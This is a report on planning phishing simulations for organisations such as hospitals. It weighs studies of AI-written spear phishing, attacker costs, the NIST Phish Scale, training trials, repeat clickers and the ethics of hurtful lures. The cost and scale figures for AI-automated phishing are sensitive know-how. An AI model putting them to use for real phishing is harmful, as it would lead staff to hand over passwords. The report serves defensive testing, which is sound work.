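The AI's click rate was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2023, but it exceeded the red team's because the red team's rate had fallen by almost half. Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) warns against comparing the absolute rates, because the company had replaced single ChatGPT prompts with AI agents between the two rounds. If its users had also become harder to fool, a nearly steady click rate would mean the AI's attacks had improved. Comparing the AI with the red team within each round therefore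 gives better evidence, and it suggests that AI was catching up.

Hoxhunt profits from concern about AI phishing, so this is weaker evidence than an independent experiment. The same caution applies to Hoxhunt's *Fight AI with AI*, which reports that AI-generated phishing rose within a single month from under 5% of detected attacks to 56% at the end of 2025. Such a sudden rise could come from a few large campaigns or from a new way of detecting AI text.

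### What the attacker pays and how many people it can reach

Czybik and colleagues at Braunschweig spent $20 on web searches, and about 50 hours on a rented graphics processor would have cost them $100. The total works out to 3 cents for each of 4,010 emails. Their paper's introduction instead gives $150 for 3,310 emails, or 4.5 cents each, which doesn't match their detailed calculation. Heiding and colleagues paid roughly 4 cents per email for AI services and estimated another cent for web addresses to send from.

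These figures exclude the cost of building the software. Heiding and colleagues estimate that building theirs took 260 hours, or $16,120 at an engineer's wage. That adds almost $5 to the cost of each email if the attacker sends 3,310, but only 16 cents if the attacker sends 100,000. They did this work by 2024, when an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, appeared. An attacker who buys a ready-made kit or has a coding agent write the software would probably pay much less now.

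The human expert at Braunschweig fooled a larger share of recipients than the software did, but needed 11 hours and 40 minutes for 100 emails, or 29 minutes of skilled work per click. Each click cost about 30 cents with the software, so the expert would have to work for about 60 cents an hour to match that price.

The income from a click is much less certain. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate for phishing, so they borrowed conversion rates from legitimate marketing, which ranged from 0.6% to 7.9% of clicks. Depending on the rate, an attacker who has to build the software would break even after 2,832 to 45,860 recipients. In Bethany and colleagues' test, 44% of the people who clicked went on to enter data, so losing a password is far more common than these conversion rates might suggest.

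The earlier budget limited the criminal to 2,400 emails because a person checked each one, but this limit can be raised. Heiding and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such checks, although their groups were too small to rule out a moderate one, and reviewers at Braunschweig had to remove only four emails. Without the checks, one processor taking 45 seconds per email could write about 54,000 emails in four weeks for around $1,350. A designer can therefore assume that an AI-assisted criminal has enough time and money to write individually to everybody in a large organisation.

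Spam filters may not help much. When Czybik and colleagues exposed the university's commercial filter to their emails, it flagged one of 3,949. (In the experiment itself, they had instructed the filter to let everything through.)

Attackers are limited more by information than by money. The search at Braunschweig found nothing about 48% of employees, and a hospital may well publish less about its nurses than a university does about its researchers. The red team should therefore collect its facts from outside, as the attacker would, and send a generic email to anyone it finds nothing about. If the rota isn't public, the email that mentioned Monday's rota change represents an attacker with inside information, and cheap AI doesn't make such attackers more common.

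### How persuasive an attacker to assume

An organisation that has run phishing simulations before can start from its own click rate for generic emails. If that rate is 4%, the Braunschweig ratio of 1.3 to 2.5 gives 5% to 10% for emails that a small, older model has personalised.

For a current model, a designer should probably assume more. The Braunschweig expert got about four times the generic click rate among comparable employees, and Heiding and colleagues' AI got between four and five times the rate of their ordinary scam email. Both ratios rest on few clicks, but four times the generic rate, or 16% in this example, is a defensible planning figure for a strong AI attacker. That figure is an extrapolation, because the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier and are now far behind current ones. Czybik and colleagues treat their expert as an upper bound on what better models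 could achieve, but that expert had only seven minutes per person, while Heiding and colleagues needed 34 minutes to do the same work by hand as thoroughly as their software.

The planning figure applies to a single email. In the experiments by Bethany, Czybik, Heiding and their colleagues, the attacker sent one message and waited for a click. A real attacker could answer a doubtful recipient's questions, or spend a week on harmless correspondence before sending a link. With AI, these longer exchanges take little work, but the click rates from these experiments don't measure how well they succeed.

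Other channels need their own evidence. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2024) ran a pilot with text messages, *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, in which willing targets ranked messages written by GPT-4 and by people. Those rankings again measure opinions rather than clicks. Heiding and colleagues left voice to future work, and none of the experiments described here used a cloned voice or a fake video call. A red team that phones employees using a clone of their manager's voice therefore can't derive an expected success rate from the email results.

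Phone calls might make an attacker stronger. In the 2026 survey by Francia and colleagues, 58 of 62 comments about the channel a message came through gave it as a reason for suspicion, often because a real request would have come by phone or company chat. An attacker who can call first may remove that doubt.

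## Choosing phishing emails and reading the click rate

A red team that knows which attacker to imitate still has to choose the phishing emails, and that choice can change the click rate tenfold. A NIST presentation illustrates this with ten click rates ranging from 3.2% to 49.3%. Managers learn very little from a report that "11% of staff clicked" unless it also describes the email.

### Rating an email with the Phish Scale

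NIST's Phish Scale rates how hard it is for people to recognise an email as phishing. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains how to apply it.

The rater first counts the cues, which are features that might give the email away or tempt someone to click. The guide lists 23 types of cue in five groups: errors, technical signs such as a misleading link, visual signs such as a missing logo, wording such as a generic greeting, and common tactics such as posing as a colleague. Every instance counts, so three spelling mistakes make three cues. Emails with fewer cues are harder to detect. The guide classes up to 8 cues as "few", 9 to 14 as "some", and 15 or more as "many".

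The rater then scores premise alignment, meaning how well the story fits the recipients' work. It has five elements, each worth 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 points. The rater adds the first four, which make an email more believable, and subtracts the fifth, which covers the recipients' training and any warnings they have had. A total of 10 or less is weak, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong.

The two results together give the difficulty:

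| Cues | Weak premise | Medium premise | Strong premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| few | moderately difficult | very difficult | very difficult |
| some | moderately to least difficult | moderately difficult | very difficult |
| many | least difficult | moderately difficult | moderately difficult |

Suppose the hospital's security office writes an email in which a ward manager asks nurses to log in and confirm their shifts on a new rota. The email contains three language mistakes, a disguised sender address, a link that hides its destination, a look-alike domain, clumsy formatting, a generic greeting and no contact details. It sets a deadline, asks for a password, hints at a penalty, imitates a work process and poses as a message from a superior. That makes 14 cues, which puts it in the "some" category.

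| Premise element | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| imitates a workplace process | 6 | managers often announce rotas by email |
| is relevant to the recipients' work | 8 | every nurse depends on the rota |
| fits current events | 6 | a new rota has just begun |
| makes people worry about not clicking | 4 | a nurse might lose a preferred shift |
| training and warnings | −4 | yearly training, but no warning about rota emails |

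The total of 20 is strong, so the email is very difficult. If the office sent it to the accounts department, the scores might be 4, 0, 2, 0 and −4. That total of 2 is weak, and the same email would be moderately to least difficult. The rating therefore depends on both the email and its audience, and under the guide, someone who knows the recipients' work should do the scoring.

The fifth element can make it hard for an organisation to tell whether training works. If the office raises that element's score after a training course, the email is rated easier, and a fall in clicks looks like the result of an easier email rather than the training. To compare click rates over time, the office should record the score but keep it fixed.

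### Counting cues when AI makes few mistakes

Fluent AI writing doesn't remove every cue, because only two of the 23 cues on the list are errors. An AI model could rewrite the rota email to remove the three mistakes, the clumsy formatting and the generic greeting, and to add a plausible signature. Eight cues would remain, including the disguised sender and the misleading link.

The count has fallen from 14 to 8, and the category from "some" to "few". But the email already had the highest difficulty rating, "very difficult", so the rewrite doesn't change the result. A designer who compares several fluent, well-targeted emails will probably find that they all have that rating.

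The remaining cues also differ in how much they help a reader. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) points out that links, urgent language and generic greetings occur in legitimate work email, so a nurse who treated every deadline as a warning would ignore much of her real mail. Some cues also make an email more persuasive. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, AI-written emails often combine more persuasion techniques than human-written ones, which rely more heavily on a few, such as authority and scarcity. The scale counts a limited-time offer and a message from a supposed boss as two cues, so a more persuasive email can be rated easier to detect.

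In 2026, NIST researchers and Walmart tested 26 cues on more than 50,000 of the company's employees. *Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) gives a click rate of 7.22% and a reporting rate of 16.81%. Preliminary results from a follow-up survey of nearly 3,000 people suggest no difference in clicking between types of cue. If that holds up, counting all types equally loses little, but it is still uncertain how much any of them helps people.

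The best evidence for the scale comes from *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), a study of 12,511 employees at a US financial technology company. Each employee was sent one of nineteen simulated phishing emails. The click rate was 7.0% for easy emails, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. Rozema and Davis regard this as the first large-scale validation of the scale.

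The published scores don't explain how the company's security staff sorted the emails into easy, medium and hard. Emails with 16 cues and the highest premise score appear at all three levels. Two of the hard emails have at least 16 cues and a weak premise, a combination that counts as least difficult in the NIST guide. On average, the hard emails on the list have slightly more cues than the easy ones (15.4 against 14.9) and a slightly weaker premise, both of which should have made them easier. Even so, the staff evidently had a good sense of which emails would fool their colleagues.

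All the listed emails have at least 13 cues, so the study provides little evidence about the clean emails that AI writes. Rozema and Davis question whether the scale will stay relevant now that AI can produce convincing phishing without the traditional flaws.

The scale is still useful as a checklist, because to score the premise, a designer has to write down why an email should work on a particular ward. But the office would get a better measure of an email's difficulty by sending it to a few hundred randomly chosen employees and counting the clicks.

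### The email matters more than the training

The clearest comparison between lures and training comes from UC San Diego Health, a large US hospital system. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) analysed eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing sent to more than 19,500 employees there in 2023. The hospital randomly divided its staff into five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked saw a training page, and each group had a different kind. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw an error message that didn't mention phishing. The hospital used ten emails and varied their order, so each email reached both trained and untrained people.

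| Topic of the email | Clicks in the untrained group | Clicks in the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| enrolment in benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Training reduced the click rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Between the weakest email and the strongest, the rate rose by 29 points. The topic alone doesn't predict the result well, because enrolment and vacation policy both concern employee benefits, yet one email fooled about four times as many people as the other. (Whether an employer should use a topic like vacation is a separate question.)

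Training may have had only a small effect because many people barely looked at it. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the sessions. The error message may also have made some people in the control group suspicious, which would make training look slightly less effective than it was. Sophos' *Phake phishing phundamental or pholly* relays another criticism, that the trial measured only clicks and so wouldn't have detected an improvement in how people reported phishing emails.

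Other trials also found little or no benefit. At the financial technology company, 10.5% of trained employees clicked, compared with 9.8% of the untrained control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Training may have helped more against the hard emails, but the control group of 462 people was too small to be sure. In an earlier poster based on about 4,000 employees, Rozema and Davis (2025) announced that interactive training raised reporting by 37%. In the full study, the reporting rate was 9.9% with interactive training and 8.9% with no training, a difference that could also be due to chance.

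The first large trial to cast doubt on such training ran from 2019 to 2020 at a logistics, finance and transport company. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,773 employees for 15 months and found that people offered voluntary training after a click became more likely to fall for later emails. Lain and colleagues suggest the training may have given people a false sense of security. Ho and colleagues describe the results of the follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, as more favourable. Training helped a little in that study, but no more than an email that only warned of consequences for failing again.

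A security office can therefore produce almost any trend it likes by changing the emails. Rozema and Davis warn that an organisation with a target such as 2% clicks can reach it by sending easy ones. Even if an office doesn't do this, a falling click rate may mean only that staff have learned to recognise a handful of templates, according to Pistachio's *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations*. Pistachio is a vendor, and its twelve months of simulation data are weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but the explanation is plausible enough that a tester should rule it out.

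### Separating harder emails from less careful staff

Suppose 5% of the hospital's staff clicked last year, before any training. This year the hospital trains half the staff and switches to AI-written emails, and 14% click. A manager who sees only these two numbers may well conclude that the training failed or that people have become careless.

The hospital can find out by keeping last year's email as a reference. It randomly chooses which half of its 3,000 employees to train first. On the day of the test, it sends the reference email to a random half of each group and the AI-written email to the rest, which makes four groups of 750. The results below are invented.

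| | Reference email | AI-written email |
|---|---|---|
| untrained staff | 5% | 15% |
| trained staff | 3% | 13% |

Untrained staff click on the reference email at the same rate as last year, so there is no sign that people have become less careful. The AI-written email raises the click rate by ten percentage points among both trained and untrained staff, and training lowers it by two. The 14% that alarmed the manager is the average of 15% for untrained staff and 13% for trained staff, so it doesn't show that training helped slightly.

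If untrained staff had instead clicked on the reference email 10% of the time, something other than the email would have changed too. The hospital might have hired many new people or run the test in an unusually hectic week. The click rate on the reference email wouldn't show which of these was the cause, but it would show that the new email wasn't responsible for the whole rise.

Groups of this size can show the effect of the email, with a 95% margin of error of about two points either way. The effect of training is only two points, so the hospital could easily miss it in a single round. Ho and colleagues could detect a similar effect because they had several times as many people and eight rounds of emails.

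An organisation can train the control group after the test. The financial technology company did this, and kept the group small, because it needed nearly all its staff to complete yearly training for regulatory reasons. Reusing the reference email is harder, since some employees will remember it from last year. An organisation that tests often can keep several reference emails with known click rates and send each person one they haven't received before.

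Security programs open links to check them, so some recorded clicks may come from software rather than people. Ho and colleagues had to discard clicks from Microsoft's network after a faulty setting let its scanner follow some of the links. If the hospital installs a new scanner between two tests, the click rate may rise even if people behave the same way.

### People who click again

Many organisations keep a list of repeat clickers. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined what such lists measure, using 17 phishing simulations that a large US university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Of the people who had clicked on one email, 20.0% clicked on the next, compared with 9.3% of those who had not.

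Some people may be consistently more likely to click, perhaps because of their job or their skill with computers. Or the first click and the training page that follows it may change how a person responds to the next email. Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click and its training page raise the chance of clicking on the next email by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. They conclude that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between people. That holds at the lower end of their range, where such differences account for almost 90% of the pattern, but the same calculation gives only about 40% at the upper end.

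Either way, the effect is in the wrong direction, because the page is supposed to make people more careful. Hydari and colleagues suspect that a friendly page with no consequences teaches people that clicking is safe. The effect almost disappeared when the page appealed to emotion and explained how to report a suspicious message.

The order of the emails also matters. A click on one email raised the chance of a click on the next by about 4 points when the two shared no persuasion techniques, and by about 11 points when their techniques were identical. So a hospital that sends three urgent messages from "the boss" in a row will probably get a longer list of repeat clickers than one that varies its emails.

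A person who hasn't clicked yet may still click later. At UC San Diego Health, about 10% of staff clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the end of the eighth month.

### When one click is enough

In Fortra's *Best funded companies open most phishing attachments*, the company's researcher John Wilson argues that the click rate is the most important measure of training because a single click can let an attacker in. But if one click is enough, the click rate has to be extremely low before it offers much protection. As with repeated break-in attempts, the chance of at least one click among *n* independent recipients with click rate *p* is

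1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The first row of the table shows an excellent click rate. The second shows the 3.9% that Czybik and colleagues reported for generic emails at Braunschweig, and the third shows the planning figure of 16% for a strong AI attacker.

| Click rate | At least one click among 10 people | At least one click among 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 3.9% | 33% | 98% |
| 16% | 83% | over 99.9% |

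With 100 recipients, the generic email already has a 98% chance of getting at least one click. The AI-written email can add at most two percentage points, so you would learn almost nothing more about whether someone will click from a test with a harder lure. To bring the chance below 50%, the hospital would need a click rate under 0.7%, and even the weakest email at UC San Diego Health got 1.8%.

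The formula somewhat exaggerates the danger, because people don't act independently. If one nurse warns the whole ward, nobody else may click. The number of clicks still matters, since sixteen stolen passwords take longer to deal with than four. Testers can also learn a great deal about a small group by using a harder lure. If only the ten people in the payroll office can authorise a transfer, a stronger email raises the attacker's chance of success from 33% to 83%.

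Whether somebody reports the email before anyone clicks is a more useful measure for the organisation as a whole. If people who report and people who click react equally fast, the chance that a report comes first is roughly the reporting rate divided by the sum of the reporting and click rates. At the financial technology company, 9.6% of recipients reported and 10.4% clicked, which gives an estimate of 48%. A report actually came first for 9 of the 17 emails that had both a report and a click, or 53%. If a harder email raised the click rate to 15% and the reporting rate stayed the same, the estimate would fall to 39%.

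For the nine emails that were reported before anyone clicked, the median time between the first report and the first click was about half an hour. Lain and colleagues found that a large company could use employees' reports to detect a new campaign within minutes, and could process the reports without much extra work. An early report helps only if someone acts on it, so a phishing simulation can also measure how long the security team takes to remove the email from everyone else's inbox.

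AI makes it harder to find the rest of a phishing campaign after one recipient reports an email. If 100 people receive the same message, one report is enough to find the other 99 copies. But if a model has written each message separately, with different senders and stories, the security team has to recognise the campaign by something else the emails share, such as the server behind the links. Rozema and Davis are unsure how useful their measure of early reporting is against such personalised attacks. A red team can test this by sending 100 individually written emails, having one recipient report theirs, and counting how many of the other 99 the security team finds.

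The hospital can also skip the email and assume that somebody has clicked. Not everyone who clicks gives away a password. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, 12.5% of recipients clicked on average, but only 3.0% entered their login details in the simulations that asked for them. Ho and colleagues recommend defences that still work after a person has been fooled, such as a physical security key for logging in, or a password manager that fills in a password only on the genuine site. To test such defences, the hospital can give the red team one nurse's real password and see how far the team gets.

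## Deciding which phishing tricks are off limits

The most effective phishing test email at UC San Diego Health was about the vacation policy. In June 2026 a Canadian health authority went further and offered its staff an extra day of vacation in a phishing test, then apologised the next day.

### The day off in Newfoundland

NL Health Services runs public health care in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada. On April 25, 2026, it launched CorCare, a shared digital health record that should cost about $600 million over ten years. Union leaders said that staff had worked mandatory overtime before the launch and that managers had denied them leave.

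On June 16, staff received an email titled "June Holiday" that thanked them for their work on CorCare and offered everyone "one additional paid day off" if they registered through a link. The authority had made up the offer for a phishing simulation. The simulation reached thousands of nurses, doctors and other workers according to CP24's *These workers thought they were getting an extra day off*, or hundreds according to ITPro's *‘They risk damaging confidence’*.

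One worker who clicked told a union that they had teared up at the email because their hard work finally seemed to have been recognised, and were then "left feeling foolish". Others asked their union, the Newfoundland and Labrador Association of Public and Private Employees (NAPE), whether the offer was real. HR Reporter's *'Nothing short of cruel'* (2026) recounts that NAPE found out that evening that it was a test. NAPE's president, Jerry Earle, said he then had to explain the test to the authority's own interim chief executive, Ron Johnson (Strickland, 2026, *Unions Want Accountability After Phishing Test by NLHS*).

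The unions accepted that hospitals need to train staff in cyber security, but objected to the choice of lure. In *Union*, a press release from the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE), provincial president Sherry Hillier wrote that the employer knew its workers were desperate for time off and "chose to exploit that feeling anyway". Yvette Coffey, president of the nurses' union, demanded that the authority honour the offer by crediting everyone with the day. Earle said that at least one specialist had decided to leave because of the email.

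Johnson called the approach "not appropriate" in the apology that NL Health Services (2026) published on June 17, and promised to review how the authority develops such exercises. He told reporters that the scenario hadn't gone through all the reviews it needed. He didn't yet know whether the authority's staff or a contractor at the consultancy Ernst & Young had written it. The authority promised to complete an investigation within two weeks. More than two months later, according to VOCM, the authority still wasn't ready to share the details and said the exercise had had "good intentions".

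Other employers have made similar apologies. On December 14, 2020, GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, sent employees a phishing test that offered a $650 bonus because the company couldn't hold its holiday party. The email came from an address on GoDaddy's own domain, and about 500 people fell for it, Copper Courier reported. They learned two days later that they had failed. GoDaddy apologised for its insensitivity but told the news agency AFP that the test "mimicked real attempts in play today", according to NDTV.

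The University of California, Santa Cruz, ran a phishing test that relied on fear. Lookout reported that on a Sunday in August 2024, the university's security team sent employees an email claiming that a colleague had caught Ebola after visiting South Africa. The same day, the campus health centre had to publish a notice, *Phishing email with misleading health information* (2024), to assure people that there were no cases.

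### "Real attackers would do it"

Criminals write phishing emails about bonuses, leave and disease because people care about these subjects. The security consultant Rob Anderson told ITPro that the best exercises use "the same sneaky tactics that threat actors may use". If a security office rules out every such topic, its staff may pass each test and still fall for a criminal's email about a fake bonus. Managers would then be reassured by results that leave out some of the most effective attacks.

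Real attacks can also do much more harm than a test that upsets employees for an afternoon. In 2021, a hacker from the Hive ransomware group used a stolen password to get into health systems in Newfoundland and Labrador. The group stole health information, and some systems were offline for months. At UC Santa Cruz, a real phishing campaign compromised more than 300 accounts, according to the university's *Security Alert*. Anyone who objects to a hurtful test has to weigh the hurt it causes against such harm, much of which falls on patients and others who never saw the email.

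The argument is strongest in two other cases, where the employers had recent evidence of what attackers do. Ehrlich (2022), in *OHSU falsely promises $7,500 to workers in phishing exercise*, reported that Oregon Health and Science University tested its staff with an email offering up to $7,500 to those in financial hardship because of the pandemic. The university had copied the wording from a real scam that thousands of its staff had received.

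In September 2026, Madison Square Garden Sports, which owns the New York Knicks basketball team, emailed some employees an offer of a championship ring as phishing bait. According to ABC News' *Knicks ownership says it used employee championship rings email as phishing bait* (2026), hackers had recently extorted the company after getting an employee's password through a similar phishing attack.

Both employers still called their choice of lure a mistake. They were under public pressure, so their apologies don't refute the argument, but the Oregon administrators gave a good reason to think that a faithful copy of a scam can repeat what was wrong with it. They wrote that the real scam had been insensitive and exploitative, and that the attempt to educate staff "felt the same way".

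An employer also has obligations to its staff that a criminal doesn't. It decides their pay and leave, so they need to be able to trust what it tells them about both. In Newfoundland, the employer had helped create the shortage of time off that made the lure work. If real attackers would use a lure, that is evidence that the test is valid, but it doesn't make the test fair to staff. Criminals also blackmail people and threaten their families, and hardly anyone thinks a security office may do that for realism.

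The comparison with a ransomware attack also overstates what a hurtful test can achieve. A test doesn't prevent an attack by itself, so the benefit of a hurtful lure is what the hospital learns from it that a milder one wouldn't show. That benefit is usually small, because training after a click has a small effect at best and somebody in a large workforce will click on almost anything. Madison Square Garden could have used a milder lure than a fake ring to find out that phishers could get an employee's password. The office can also prevent much of the false comfort by reporting the click rate alongside a list of the tricks it left out.

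Hurtful lures plausibly damage trust, but there is little evidence that they do. Simon McNally of the technology company Thales told ITPro that lures about pay or leave may make staff doubt genuine internal messages. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, warns that people who fear punishment report attacks late or not at all. In its laboratory experiment, brief training, mandatory courses and fines all made people better at handling phishing, but participants saw the courses and fines as relatively unfair, and both seemed to raise their anxiety. The experiment varied what happened after a click, so it doesn't show how hurtful lures affect people.

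A hospital could measure the damage from a disputed test by sending the same harmless reference email before and after the test and comparing the reporting rates. In Newfoundland, some workers sensibly asked their union about the June Holiday, but a security team can't act on a warning that goes only to a union.

### How hard a lure is and how much it hurts

An email can be easy to detect and still hurt the people who believe it. The next table includes a case Anderson described to ITPro, in which a British police force sent its staff a fairly typical phishing test.

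| Test | What affected the difficulty | What made it hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland day off | fitted the CorCare launch, but came from an outside domain | staff had been denied leave |
| GoDaddy bonus | came from the company's own domain, shortly before Christmas | the money didn't exist, and the truth took two days |
| Santa Cruz Ebola alert | looked like an emergency notice and linked to a convincing fake website | people feared for their health |
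| British police test | used typical phishing tactics | the force had announced likely redundancies a week earlier, and its message to those who clicked began with "whoops" |

The Newfoundland authority could have made its email harder to spot without making it crueller by sending it from a familiar address. It could also have removed most of the hurt, while keeping the difficulty about the same, by asking staff to renew their CorCare login. That request would have fitted the launch just as well, and staff would still have had to check the sender, open the real site separately and report the message.

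NIST's Phish Scale doesn't measure how much an email hurts the people who receive it, and it gives an email a higher premise score for being topical or worrying. A security office that uses the scale to look for harder emails will therefore tend to pick the topics its staff are most upset about. Someone outside that office should judge the hurt separately, based on the recipient in the worst position rather than the average one. A nurse with savings may shrug off a fake hardship grant that a colleague behind on rent has already counted on.

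A topic does not have to be off limits just because people care about it. A test email about a vacation policy update can work without promising anyone extra leave, but it would be a worse choice at a hospital that has just cancelled everyone's summer leave.

Some lures have no gentle equivalent because they work by provoking strong emotion. The office can't learn how people behave when they are overjoyed or frightened by sending them a login reminder. But it can prepare people for such lures without fooling them. The Oregon university already had a real scam email and could have shown it to everyone, labeled as a scam.

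### What researchers have to do before they deceive people

University researchers normally need an ethics board's approval before they can deceive people in a study. US federal rules for research on human subjects, known as the Common Rule, let a board waive informed consent only if the study poses minimal risk, couldn't practicably be done without the waiver, and doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must also debrief participants by explaining the study to them afterwards.

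In *Ethics and Phishing Experiments* (2018), David Resnik and Peter Finn accept phishing experiments on people who haven't consented if the researchers minimise the risks, protect privacy and confidentiality, let people opt out beforehand, and debrief them afterwards. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* notes that several scholars defend deception in research, especially when a debriefing follows. It also lists tricking staff to raise their security awareness as a deception that some people consider ethical.

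A company that tests its own staff for its own purposes usually isn't doing research in the legal sense, so no ethics board gets involved. Workplace tests often fall short of the research conditions in several ways:

- **Necessity.** Researchers have to show that they can't answer their question without deception. A security office that runs a test every quarter may never ask.
- **Opting out.** Employees rarely get the chance, and leaving a job is much harder than leaving a study.
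- **Confidentiality.** In CREST's survey on how organisations handle staff who cause security risks, 63% informed the person's line manager, 42% used disciplinary measures and 15% named and shamed people. (The survey covered more than phishing.)
- **Debriefing.** GoDaddy told people that they had failed. In Oregon, the link led to a page that explained the exercise, so someone who read the email and meant to apply that evening would have gone on expecting the money.
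- **Review.** In Newfoundland, the chief executive himself admitted that the review had been inadequate.

A hospital can ask staff for consent to phishing tests without announcing the day or the topic. General notice puts people on their guard less than those details would. At TU Braunschweig, about 10% clicked on the AI-personalised emails despite a week's notice. The hospital can tell new employees that it runs such tests, publish the topics it will never use, and let people opt out without giving a reason. The click rate will then cover only those who stayed in, and the hospital should say so when it reports the figure. CREST also advises against running simulations in secret, because staff who feel watched come to see the security team as an enemy.

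Debriefing should reach everyone who received the email, including those who didn't click, and should withdraw the false claim before offering any advice. For learning, the timing is flexible. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, people who were told of their mistake and trained a day later did about as well afterwards as those who were told and trained at once. But a false belief can do harm overnight, so a lure that might lead people to change their plans needs a correction the same day.

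### What AI adds

To imitate a criminal who uses AI, a security office may have to build the same tools. If a hospital runs profiling software like Braunschweig's on 3,000 employees, it creates a file on each of them that it had no reason to keep before. The software may find a nurse's illness, union activity or political views, which she may have good reasons not to share with her employer.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers this kind of collection even if the facts are public. An organisation needs a legal basis for using personal data and may collect only what its purpose requires. The dark-patterns paper points out that consent is one of several legal bases. It is a weak one for employers because the European Data Protection Board, in its 2020 guidelines on consent, doubts that employees can freely refuse their employer. A hospital would more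 likely have to argue that its interest in security outweighs the intrusion, which is easier to justify for job titles and conference talks than for family photographs.

The hospital can reduce the intrusion by giving the software a short list of permitted facts and deleting the profiles after the test. It can also use small models that run on its own computers, like those at Braunschweig, to avoid sending the profiles to an AI company. These limits make the simulated attacker somewhat weaker than a real one, which the test report should mention.

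Having software write the emails creates another problem, because a committee that can approve one email can't foresee 3,000 different ones. Suppose the software finds that a porter is raising money for a sick child and writes to him as a donor. The hospital would then have sent a lure that nobody chose. The Braunschweig reviewers removed only four emails, which suggests that such accidents may be rare, but also that somebody has to look for them. An employer has to make this check, even though a criminal can save time by skipping it.

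Imitating a colleague involves someone who isn't being tested. A nurse who gives away her password to an email in her ward manager's name may trust the manager's next message less, although the manager had nothing to do with it. The office can ask the manager for permission or invent a plausible employee. In a survey by Francia and colleagues, each participant named a coworker. The researchers told participants not to supply anything confidential, and the resulting emails never reached an inbox.

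A cloned voice needs more protection. The hospital needs recordings of a real person, and the finished clone could help a thief as much as the red team. The person should agree to this particular use, and the red team should delete the clone afterwards. A phone call also puts people under more pressure than an email, because they have to respond while the caller waits. Some jurisdictions require everyone on the line to consent before the red team can record the call.

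The office might want to train a model on two years of staff email to imitate how each department writes. Those messages contain details about patients, complaints about managers and notes from sick employees, and nobody wrote them for this purpose. Trained models can reproduce passages from their training data, and removing one person's messages from a finished model is difficult. Realism is also a weak justification, because an outside criminal would have such a collection only after breaking into the mailboxes. The office could get much of the same effect by showing an existing model a few messages from a manager who has agreed to it.

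### Ways to test without tricking anyone

In *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024), Matt Linton of Google proposed treating phishing tests like fire drills. Employees would get an email, openly labelled as a drill, that explains how to recognise phishing and asks them to report it. The drill tests whether people can find the report button and how quickly the security team reacts, but not whether people would have recognised a real attack.

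An announced drill may still provide much of the training benefit of a deceptive one. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* followed 4,554 employees and concluded that phishing tests help mainly by reminding people of the threat, which an announced drill could also do. But the reminders in that study came from deceptive tests and from warnings about failing them, so it doesn't establish that an announced drill works equally well.

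Surveys are better than field experiments for comparing lures. Francia and colleagues considered a field experiment but decided against sending highly personalised deceptive messages to real workplaces. Their participants knew that every message was a simulation, could withdraw without penalty, and explained their reactions in writing, which people rarely do after clicking a link in their inbox. A hospital could use the same method to ask staff about lures that promise fake bonuses.

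Volunteers can agree to receive deceptive emails over the next six months without knowing when, and can exclude topics such as illness or bereavement. Their clicks are real behaviour, but people who volunteer may be more alert than their colleagues or more interested in security. The consent also has to cover what the test involves. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails", which are quite different from phishing emails.

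Finally, the office can test the procedure instead of the person. *‘The gap was not the awareness’* (Sataua, 2026) describes a survey in which 44% of security professionals said an AI-driven phishing attack had got through at their company in the past year. Nearly a quarter said that multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, was optional. An office can find such a gap by checking its own settings. To check payments, it can review the last fifty changes to suppliers' bank details and count how often someone phoned the supplier on a known number before approving the change.

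| Method | What it measures well | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| announced drill | how people report and how the security team responds | whether people recognise an attack |
| disclosed survey | which lures seem convincing, and why | behaviour in a busy inbox |
| consenting volunteers | real clicks, even on upsetting topics | the click rate of the whole staff |
| check of login or payment procedures | whether one mistake leads to serious damage | how often people make that mistake |

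A deceptive test of unselected staff is still the best way to estimate how many of them would click. A hospital that needs this estimate has a reason to deceive its staff, but it seldom needs to use the cruellest lure.

### An approval procedure

Anderson recommends consulting human resources, communications and senior leadership before a campaign begins. A staff representative should be there too, since the unions in Newfoundland saw at once what the authority had missed. The security office would answer six questions in writing, and any of these reviewers could stop the test:

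1. What will the organisation decide on the basis of the result, and could a test without deception inform that decision?
2. Could the attacker in the profile know and do everything the lure requires?
3. What would the recipient in the worst position believe, and what might that person do before learning the truth?
4. Would another story be about as hard to detect and hurt less?
5. Whose personal data, name or voice does the test use, and has that person agreed?
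6. Who will tell everyone the truth, when, and who will see individual results?

The reviewers should also check the calendar shortly before launch, because a harmless email can become hurtful if the organisation announces redundancies that week.

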